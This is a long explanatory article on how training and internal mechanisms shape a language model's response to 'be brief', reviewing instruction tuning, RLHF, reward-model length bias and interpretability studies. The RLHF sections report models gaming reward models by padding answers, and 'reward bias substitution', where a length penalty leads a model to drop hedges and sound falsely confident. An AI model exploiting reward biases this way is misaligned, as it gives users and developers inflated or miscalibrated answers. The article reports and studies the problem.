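None of the rules depends on what the instruction means, so if the answer is relevant, it's because the base model made relevant words likely. The base model could also still respond to "be brief". Suppose the instruction raises the base model's score for the end token by 1.6 points. The first rule adds 0.06 points per token, so the end token would reach any given total about 27 tokens sooner. In practice the base model's scores change from word to word, but the instruction can still have an effect with the rules in place.

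In the blog post, Hewitt says that models trained on a single task probably don't learn these particular rules. The experiment shows only that a simple change can produce passable answers. Few of those answers were very good, and a model that beats its instruction-tuned counterpart a quarter of the time is clearly worse.

### Training on scrambled instructions

Damaging the instructions instead of removing them also does little harm on standard tests. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained Qwen and Llama models on about 123,000 examples after deleting, replacing, inserting, misspelling or reordering words in the instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.1% after training on intact instructions and 78.6% when every instruction was damaged. Larger models benefited from the damaged instructions more consistently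 than smaller ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers shuffled all the words of every training instruction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the shuffled instructions scored 58.0% on school maths problems, compared with 56.0% after training on the originals. But the same model scored 55.8% with no instruction tuning, and the test prompts contained worked examples that showed it what to do. Because performance on this test barely depends on instruction tuning, we can't learn much from it about how damaged instructions affect that tuning.

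In one of the study's examples, the original instruction asked for a paragraph "in a shorter, easier to understand form". After the researchers' program replaced some words, the instruction asked only for a new version that was easier to understand, but the response in the training data stayed the same. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to shorten texts without being asked, and its MMLU score would not show this.

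Key words mattered when the models answered questions, and "be brief" has only one, "brief". The larger Llama could still choose the phrase with its adjectives in the correct order when the question contained spelling mistakes or lacked minor words. It failed when "following" replaced "correct", and when "sentence" and "order" were missing.

### How superficial is the change?

The strongest objection to the evidence from LIMA is that a judge comparing answers can reward a chatbot's style even when most of the answers are wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new maths problems and the maths model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the LIMA study's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the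 maths model's in only 0.24%. On questions that required several steps of reasoning about facts, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues also separated mistakes in format from mistakes in reasoning. About 100 examples fixed most format errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning kept improving with thousands more, and accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the change from tuning is stylistic but that reasoning may be less superficial.

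Part of this dispute is about definitions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) asks what share of the change is superficial, and counts only what a model can gain through retraining its final output layer. By that standard, mathematical reasoning requires more than superficial changes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reject this definition because useful knowledge could be easy to reach in other ways. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

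C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with model θ on task T ≥ δ }

P is a computer program that can use the model's weights θ, and δ is the target score. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program reaches δ, the model already held most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so the researchers searched for short ones and used their lengths as an upper limit.

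For Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised accuracy on school maths to 72.2%. The researchers see such results as support for the hypothesis. They answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, so a good score can take few bits to reach even if the best possible score needs far more data.

Their results on IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, bear more directly on "be brief". The pretrained Olmo3-7B reached a best score of 68.5%, compared with 26.6% for the same network with random weights, so pretraining helped a great deal. But reaching that score took about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, five times as much as the same model needed for its best score in maths. At least with the methods they tried, obeying stated constraints therefore took more than switching on a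 style the model already had.

Base models may also differ greatly from one another. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) examined seven base models and their tuned versions for an internal signal linked to explaining by analogy. Every base model had the signal, but it had little effect on Gemma-2's output before tuning, while the Qwen-2.5 base models could already use it. The study concludes that tuning gradually connects existing signals to the model's output. Analogy is a matter of style, as brevity often is, but the researchers left related styles such as simplification for future work.

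In the models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to IFEval scores after full post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). Post-training cut the program size needed to bring out these abilities from megabytes to about a kilobyte, the size of a short prompt. Some of this reduction may reflect practice, because the developers had included training data for IFEval. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from instruction tuning alone.

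## What does human feedback add, and why are default answers long?

Instruction tuning trains a model only on good responses. If a training instruction asks for two sentences, the model learns from a two-sentence answer and never from one that ran to two pages. RLHF adds information about worse answers by having people compare several answers to the same prompt, then training the model to make the kind they prefer more likely.

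### The InstructGPT method

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and trained the models in three stages.

1. Labelers wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations, which is ordinary instruction tuning.
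2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward.
3. The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts without any human involvement. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

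In the second stage, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeler preferred, y_l the other answer and r the reward. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a labeler prefers the first. If the first answer's reward is 2 points higher, the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer it 88% of the time. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences.

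In the third stage, the model maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from the first stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and β sets its strength. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers. Without it, the model could move towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

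Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results reflect both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning, but models trained only on the demonstrations ranked below those that also had reinforcement learning.

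InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. In one example, the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began the story. It still did poorly on some requests, such as those for a summary in a set number of sentences.

The training could also lengthen answers by accident. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about what is known, and they suspect the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

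### Newer kinds of feedback

Current training often uses other sources of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes two of them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model replaces the labelers, which makes feedback easier to collect but passes on that model's blind spots. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. Developers can also have a judge score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two main forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

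A program can count words, so developers can reward a model for keeping to an exact limit. "Be brief" doesn't specify a limit, so unless the developers choose one, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer was brief enough.

### How a reward changes the chance of a short answer

The objective in the third stage has a known best solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state as

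π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one. This follows because r − β log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all answers at the optimum. If it were higher for one answer, moving a little probability to that answer would raise the average. Real training only approximates this solution.

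For two answers, the formula says how their odds change:

new odds of short against long = old odds × exp((r(x, short) − r(x, long))/β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model from the first stage can give only one short and one long answer. After "be brief" it gives the short one with probability 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. The reward model scores the short answer 2 points higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the probability rises to 45%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to 86%. Halving β has the same effect as doubling all the rewards, so we can infer little about the trained model from a reward gap unless we also know β.

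The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so training can make the same short answer more likely after "be brief" and less likely after "explain in detail". The reward model learns this only if labelers judge answers against the prompt, and some developers ask them to. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgements, rated verbosity against the length the prompt called for, so two answers of the same length could get different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" counted as succinct, while "yes" plus a restatement of the question and an explanation counted as verbose.

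### Why longer answers tend to win

Most prompts don't mention length, and people comparing answers to them often choose the longer one. For the PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated up to four models' answers to each on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured 12 features of the answers and found that length had the strongest link with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

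Some of this preference was reasonable. The median answer had only 57 words, and 24% of participants asked at least once in their comments for longer or more detailed answers, compared with 7% who asked for shorter ones. (The rules used to find these requests missed most of them, so the real shares are probably higher.) Length mattered less to people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, and it mattered more when the prompt was long. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, which may or may not have been true.

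Other results look more like a bias toward length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred ones were systematically longer, even though preference was a poor guide to safety. Using AI judges doesn't solve the problem. When AI judges ranked medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3 places better in six-turn conversations from another set. The researchers controlled for which model wrote the answer, but longer answers may still have contained more useful information.

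A reward model can turn a modest preference for longer answers into a strong one because length is so easy to learn. In the test data used by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that simply counted words would be right that often. An earlier paper, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the scores rose strongly with length. Zhao and colleagues found that extra words raise the reward a lot for short answers and much less for long ones, and sometimes lower it slightly for very long ones.

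### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's benefit came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). In one version they used an ordinary reward model. In another they replaced it with a formula that ignored everything except length:

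r(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

L is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens, chosen for each dataset. The reward rises as the answer's length approaches L and falls once the answer is longer. Language models simulating human judges then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
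| Average tokens after ordinary RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as the reward model, though it didn't depend on whether an answer was correct or even relevant. Singhal and colleagues also compared rewards before and after ordinary RLHF. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained on WebGPT. On RLCD 27% remained, and on Stack 53%, where the answers were already close to the length limit before training and could not get much longer.

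The length-only training must have changed more than the length of the answers. To test whether the judges simply liked long answers, Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens, more than the 118 from the length-only training, yet they won only 48% of comparisons. The training also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to earn the reward.

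They then tried to remove the bias. On the WebGPT dataset, the ordinary reward model agreed with human choices 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.72. Balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation, but agreement fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little from that dataset besides a preference for length. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage slowed the growth in length but didn't stop it, and always lowered the final reward.

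### Corrections to length bias

More recent work shows that training can improve answers without making them longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A method that rescales the rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8.

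Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padding raised the average length from 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at telling the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, penalised the padding and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

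Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the reward model. They averaged its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading an answer, separately for padded and concise answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents verbosity. Removing that direction before the model computes its reward reduced the bias in both old and new models, which remained about as accurate on a general test. In a later test by Lamparth and colleagues, who share several researchers with the first group, the method improved results with four of five reward models.

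The simplest correction is to subtract points for every token, but this can make the model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with no penalty and with two strengths of penalty. The stronger penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write out its answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence, and that confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty had neither effect.

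They call this "reward bias substitution". Once longer answers stop earning more reward, training pushes harder on another feature that raises the reward model's score. Dropping hedges can raise the score in two ways, because it shortens the answer and makes the wording more confident, which reward models tend to score higher. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

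### "Be brief" against a trained default

If the reward model favours long answers, the words "be brief" have to overcome that preference. Return to the example with two possible answers, and suppose that the reward model adds one point to the long answer whatever the prompt says. To isolate the effect of the reward, suppose too that the starting probability of the short answer is 10% with or without the instruction. (A real starting model would already respond to it to some extent.)

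| Prompt and reward model | Lead of the short answer | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be brief", no length bias | +2 points | 45% | 86% |
| "Be brief", length bias | +1 point | 23% | 45% |
| No instruction, no length bias | 0 points | 10% | 10% |
| No instruction, length bias | −1 point | 4% | 1.5% |

With β = 1, the bias cuts the chance of a short answer after "be brief" from 45% to 23%. As with tuning on long answers, the instruction still multiplies the odds of a short answer by the same factor, here 7.4, but the odds start lower.

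A penalty on every token works the same way in reverse. It lowers the reward for a given answer by the same amount whether or not the user asked for brevity, so it changes the default length but not the effect of the instruction. For a model to become more responsive to "be brief", the reward for a short answer has to differ more between prompts that ask for brevity and prompts that don't. That requires comparisons in which users asked for short answers and judges took the request into account.

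The default isn't so strong that users can't shift it, as Alyosify and colleagues showed with the words "Be concise".

### Making short answers the default

RLHF is only one source of long answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) cites evidence that instruction tuning works well when developers pick the longest examples in a dataset, so a developer who wants good scores has a reason to train on long text before any human feedback. Training on concise text should make answers shorter, as An and colleagues found with a model trained on edited news passages.

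*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a larger test with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The company trained pairs of models from the same starting language model, using the same training process. One model in each pair learned from a public dataset, and the other learned from a version that DatologyAI had curated to be concise and correct. The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks.

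| Parameters | Tokens, original data | Tokens, curated data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

The curated data made the models briefer and more accurate, but the brevity didn't cause the gain in accuracy. Among answers of the same length on the same benchmark, the curated models were still right about 17.6 percentage points more often. The data was probably better in other ways too, though DatologyAI was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that.

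Many of the benchmark questions need only a word or a number. The median answer from the largest curated model was three tokens long, so the averages are weak evidence about explanations or essays. Image captions are closer to open-ended writing. In the 2-billion-parameter pair, curation shortened captions by 59%, yet the shorter captions mentioned slightly more of the objects in the picture, and an AI judge rated them slightly more precise.

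The models were brief with no instruction, no penalty in the reward and no token limit. The comparison doesn't show whether they could still write at length when a user asked.

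## What happens inside the model when it is asked for a short answer?

After training, the words "be brief" can affect an answer only through the numbers the network computes from them. Researchers can record those numbers and change them partway through a computation to see how the answer changes. They have traced fairly well how a request for an exact number of words reaches the end of a sentence. Vague requests are harder to trace, and the most direct evidence comes from a study that turned a request for brevity into a vector.

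### From the instruction to the next token

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the context and updates it layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention first adds information from other positions to each hidden state, then a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds the result.

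For attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its hidden state, all of which are again lists of numbers. The network compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to t, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

outputₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ, where aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ · kᵤ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and u runs over the same positions as s. Every layer does this in many parallel units, called attention heads, each with its own weights.

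Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context has ten tokens and the model is about to start its answer. In one attention head, the query scores 3 against the key for "brief" and 0 against the other nine. Since e³ is about 20, "brief" gets 20/29, or 69%, of the attention weight, and most of what this head adds comes from that word. After 40 tokens of answer that also score 0, its share falls to 20/69, or 29%. The instruction keeps its influence in a long answer only if later queries match it better or other heads make up for the loss.

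Information flows only from left to right, so in "Why is the sky blue? Be brief.", the question can affect the hidden state for "brief", but the request can't affect the hidden states for the question. The answer can't change the request's hidden states either, so the request's keys and values stay the same throughout the answer, and only the query compared with them changes with each new token.

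After the last layer, the network scores each token w by the dot product o_w · h, where h is the hidden state at the last position and o_w is a fixed vector for that token. The instruction raises the end token's score if it adds something to h that points in roughly the same direction as the end token's vector. It changes the scores of ordinary words through the same mechanism.

### Where the network uses the instruction

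A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. To test whether some information is present, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the information from the hidden state. If the probe predicts well, the information can be decoded. To test whether the network uses it, they have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. One way is activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other at a chosen token and layer, and let the network finish the computation.

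In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used patching, which copies hidden states from one prompt into another, on three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of one field in a single word. They copied the hidden state at the requested field's name from a prompt that asked for the fruit into one that asked for the glyph. In the early layers, this usually changed the answer from "sigma" to "orange". Beyond a certain layer it almost never did, presumably because information about the request had already reached later positions in the prompt.

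Copying the hidden state of the prompt's last token did nothing in the early layers. It began to change answers only after the field's name had lost its influence, and it never became as effective as copying the hidden state of that name. Information about the request had apparently moved, at least partly, from the field's name to the last token, where the answer begins.

With a one-word answer, the model never has to go back to the instruction. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied longer outputs with explicit length instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct almost always gets the length right up to 10 words, and its median error at 24 words is below four words.

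The researchers compared prompts that asked for different lengths but produced sentences with the same beginning. For example, one prompt might ask for six words and another for ten, and both sentences might start with the same five. The researchers would stop the ten-word sentence after those five words and replace the hidden state of "-word", the token that follows the number in the prompt, with the one from the six-word prompt. If the score then rose for "telescope", the last word of the six-word sentence, the copied state had shortened the sentence.

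Copying the hidden state at "-word" raised the score sharply from about layer 4 onwards but had almost no effect after layer 18. The requested length therefore reaches "-word" early in the network, which passes it on to later tokens by layer 18. A probe might still find the length in that hidden state at layer 30, but it would no longer affect the sentence.

Only three attention heads in layer 18 drew noticeably on "-word" while the model wrote. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Their combined output grew steadily and peaked right before the target in both short and long sentences, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. This growth is only observational evidence, but it fits the patching result well.

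The way these heads match queries with keys could explain the countdown. In tests with strings of random characters, the keys for different target lengths lay along a curve. The queries for different positions lay along a similar curve, aligned so that the query for each position best matched the key for the same length.

If the lengths from 0 to 24 are spread evenly around a half circle, 7.5 degrees apart, the match between a target n and a position t is cos(7.5° × (n − t)). For a target of ten words, the match is 0.26 at the start, 0.79 after five words and 1 after ten. The head's attention to the instruction therefore rises as the answer nears the target length, which produces a countdown without subtracting one number from another.

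"Be brief" contains no number, but the model can also use a length that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave a model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, each between backticks, and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the hidden states at the closing backticks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually predicted an end close to the shorter length. The hidden states at the closing backticks therefore contain the length of each example. Sample replies in a prompt may set the length of the next reply in a similar way, since each also ends with a marker. With "be brief" alone, the target length would have to come from what the model learned in training about how long brief answers are.

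### Can a probe predict the length before the first token?

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear probe to predict the length of an answer from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The probe multiplied each number in the hidden states by a weight and added up the results. Such a simple probe can't do much computation of its own, so the information about length must already be in the hidden states in a fairly direct form.

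On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe's predictions of Llama-3.1-8B's answer lengths were off by 42 tokens on average. Always guessing the median length gave an error of 59 tokens. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because sampling produces a different answer each time. When the researchers drew ten answers to each problem, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. The probe thus achieved about two thirds of the improvement over a constant guess that is possible from the prompt alone.

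None of these maths prompts included an instruction about length, and the system prompt only told the model to solve problems step by step. The experiment shows that the expected length of an ordinary answer can be decoded, but not how "be brief" would change that estimate.

It is also unclear whether the network represents length itself. A formula that used only the question's length and vocabulary achieved half of the probe's improvement, reducing the error to 50.5 tokens. Problems that take more steps have longer solutions, so a probe could predict length from information in the hidden states about the steps.

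A second probe estimated the number of tokens still to come at every point in the answer. Its average error was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for a baseline that took the first estimate and subtracted one for each token written, so the hidden states gain information about length as the answer proceeds. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which usually means it is about to redo part of its work. But "Wait" tends to come before long passages, so the probe may just have learned to react to that word.

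Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the output by adding that direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model solved the problems. They scaled the direction to length one and multiplied it by a strength between −12 and +12. The table gives the average number of tokens for some of these strengths, with answers capped at 1,024.

| Layer | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
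|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At layer 24, the average answer length changed smoothly, from 227 tokens down to 155 and up to 283. Results at the other layers were less regular. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened the answers when it should have lengthened them, and at layer 16 the same strength made two thirds of the answers reach the length cap. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing all the results, and they didn't measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

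They also did not add a random direction of the same size for comparison. Any disturbance might change the length of a model's answers, but a random one would be less likely to shorten them when subtracted and lengthen them when added, as their direction did at layer 24.

Even with a random-direction control, the steering experiment would not show whether the model normally uses the estimate. It shows that later layers respond when researchers push hidden states along this direction. To show that those layers respond to naturally occurring values, researchers would have to remove or swap the values during ordinary writing, much as Dunefsky and colleagues did with "-word". Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this under the heading "Usability is not use."

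### Counting the tokens already written

To stop after a given number of words, a model needs its current position in the text as well as the target length. Moon, Choi and colleagues found the position in an early part of the network in *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025). They had models shorten news sentences and recorded the output of several components at each step. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from one component's output, how many tokens of the summary the model had written.

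Attention in the second layer gave the best predictions. In most of the models and prompts tested, its output explained between 94% and 99% of the variation in the count. This is not very surprising, because a transformer needs information about token order for almost everything it does, and the predictions were about as good when the prompt didn't mention length. The count measures how far the summary has got, not how long it should be.

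The prompt made more difference to individual units, meaning single numbers in the attention output. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the best single unit explained 11% of the variation when the prompt gave no length and 38% with the "Priming" prompt, which states the length of the original sentence and how many tokens to keep and delete.

Moon and colleagues then multiplied the units that best predicted the count by a fixed factor while the model wrote. In one example, the model summarised a 22-word sentence in seven words without this change. Multiplying the ten best predictors by −10 lengthened the summary to 19 words, while multiplying them by 10 shortened it to six. Applying the same factors to the ten worst predictors did not change the summary. The steering experiment on maths problems lacked this useful control.

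Multiplying a unit that grows with the count might make later layers respond as if the model had already written more, which would explain why it stops earlier. But without further training, Moon and colleagues could shorten summaries this way only with the Priming prompt. When the prompt gave no length, or only the number of tokens to delete, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. A prompt like "be brief" is more like those prompts than like Priming.

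In newer models whose attention heads share keys and values, such as the Llama 3 family, scaling the units didn't control length until the researchers fine-tuned the models on summaries. Yet the count was just as easy to decode from Llama-3-8B as from the older models. The network may use other units to control length, or it may use the count for something else.

### Turning "be brief" into a vector

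Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, started from the instruction itself. They took a set of requests and made two versions of each, one plain and one with an added sentence such as "The answer should be brief". For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state without the instruction from the one with it, both at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the differences:

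v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state with the instruction, and hᵢ is the hidden state without it. The requests cover different topics, so most of what is specific to one topic cancels out in the average, and v keeps what the instruction changed. The researchers scaled v to length one to get the vector u. While the model answered new requests, they added c × u to the hidden state of every token at one layer, where the weight c sets the strength.

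Such a vector could shorten an answer by raising the end token's score. By the arithmetic from the first section, adding it just before the final scores would change the end token's score by c × (o_end · u). With a dot product of 0.08 and a weight c of 20, that is 1.6 points, enough to multiply the odds of stopping by about five if the other scores stayed the same. In reality, the remaining layers transform the vector first, and it also shifts the scores of all the other tokens.

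Stolfo and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, with 50 requests that contained no length instruction. Higher weights gave shorter answers. Here are the results for one request, for a film plot with a dream, a fist fight and a superpower:

| Weight | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The 23-word answer is a complete plot in which a girl dreams of a superpower, fights a rival and saves her village. The original answer opened differently, with a young artist in a city called New Haven. The researchers used greedy decoding, so raising only the end token's score could only have cut the original text short, as Lee showed. The vector must therefore have changed the scores of ordinary words too, as the written instruction does.

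It also helped when the prompt stated a limit. On 200 requests for at most one, two, three, four or five sentences, a weight of 20 made the model keep to each limit more often. The answers generally became shorter without shrinking to a few words.

Adding an instruction's vector doesn't always make the model follow the instruction. When Stolfo and colleagues made a vector from requests not to use a certain word, it raised that word's score, evidently because the requests had mentioned the word. They got the intended effect by subtracting a vector made from requests to include the word. In their tests, steering also made some answers repetitive or nonsensical.

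The vector comes from the change that "be brief" makes at the last prompt token. Adding it shortens answers even when the instruction is absent, which is stronger evidence about the instruction than a probe could give. So that change is enough to make an answer brief, provided it is added at every position and at a suitable strength.

The model may not normally depend on that change. When "be brief" is in the context, later tokens can also attend to it directly, as the countdown heads do with "-word". Subtracting the vector while the instruction stays in the prompt would test this. If the answers remained short, the model would have another way to follow the instruction.

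Stolfo and colleagues also took a vector for conciseness from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and added it to the base model. The base model's output became shorter as the vector's weight increased, so its later layers could already turn this direction into shorter text before any training as an assistant. This is consistent with evidence that instruction tuning builds on abilities from pretraining. But the vector came from the tuned model, and a base model given "be brief" might produce a much weaker version of it.

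### Does the model choose an ending in advance?

A brief answer often has to be compact from its first sentence, so it matters whether a model can prepare for an ending many tokens away. The best-known evidence that it can comes from rhyming poetry. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

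Anthropic's researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each stand for something recognisable, such as a word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the likely ending, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. Because changing the features changed the line, this is evidence that the model uses them. However, the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

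Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that many claims about planning rest on decoding alone. Their counterexample is a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance, yet the task needs no plan. They propose that planning requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word and to write a context that leads up to it.

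Qwen3-14B met both conditions in a simple case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and switching such features off made it worse at choosing "an". The results on rhyming couplets were mixed. When Hanna and Ameisen changed features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen models ended the second line on a different sound about 40% of the time. But the words in between did little to set up the new rhyme, since the models were just as likely to produce it after the line they had originally written.

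Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it at the line break. Features for a rhyme word affected the output only right next to the position where the model was about to write that word. When Jacopin added one of these features at the line break, its word usually became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

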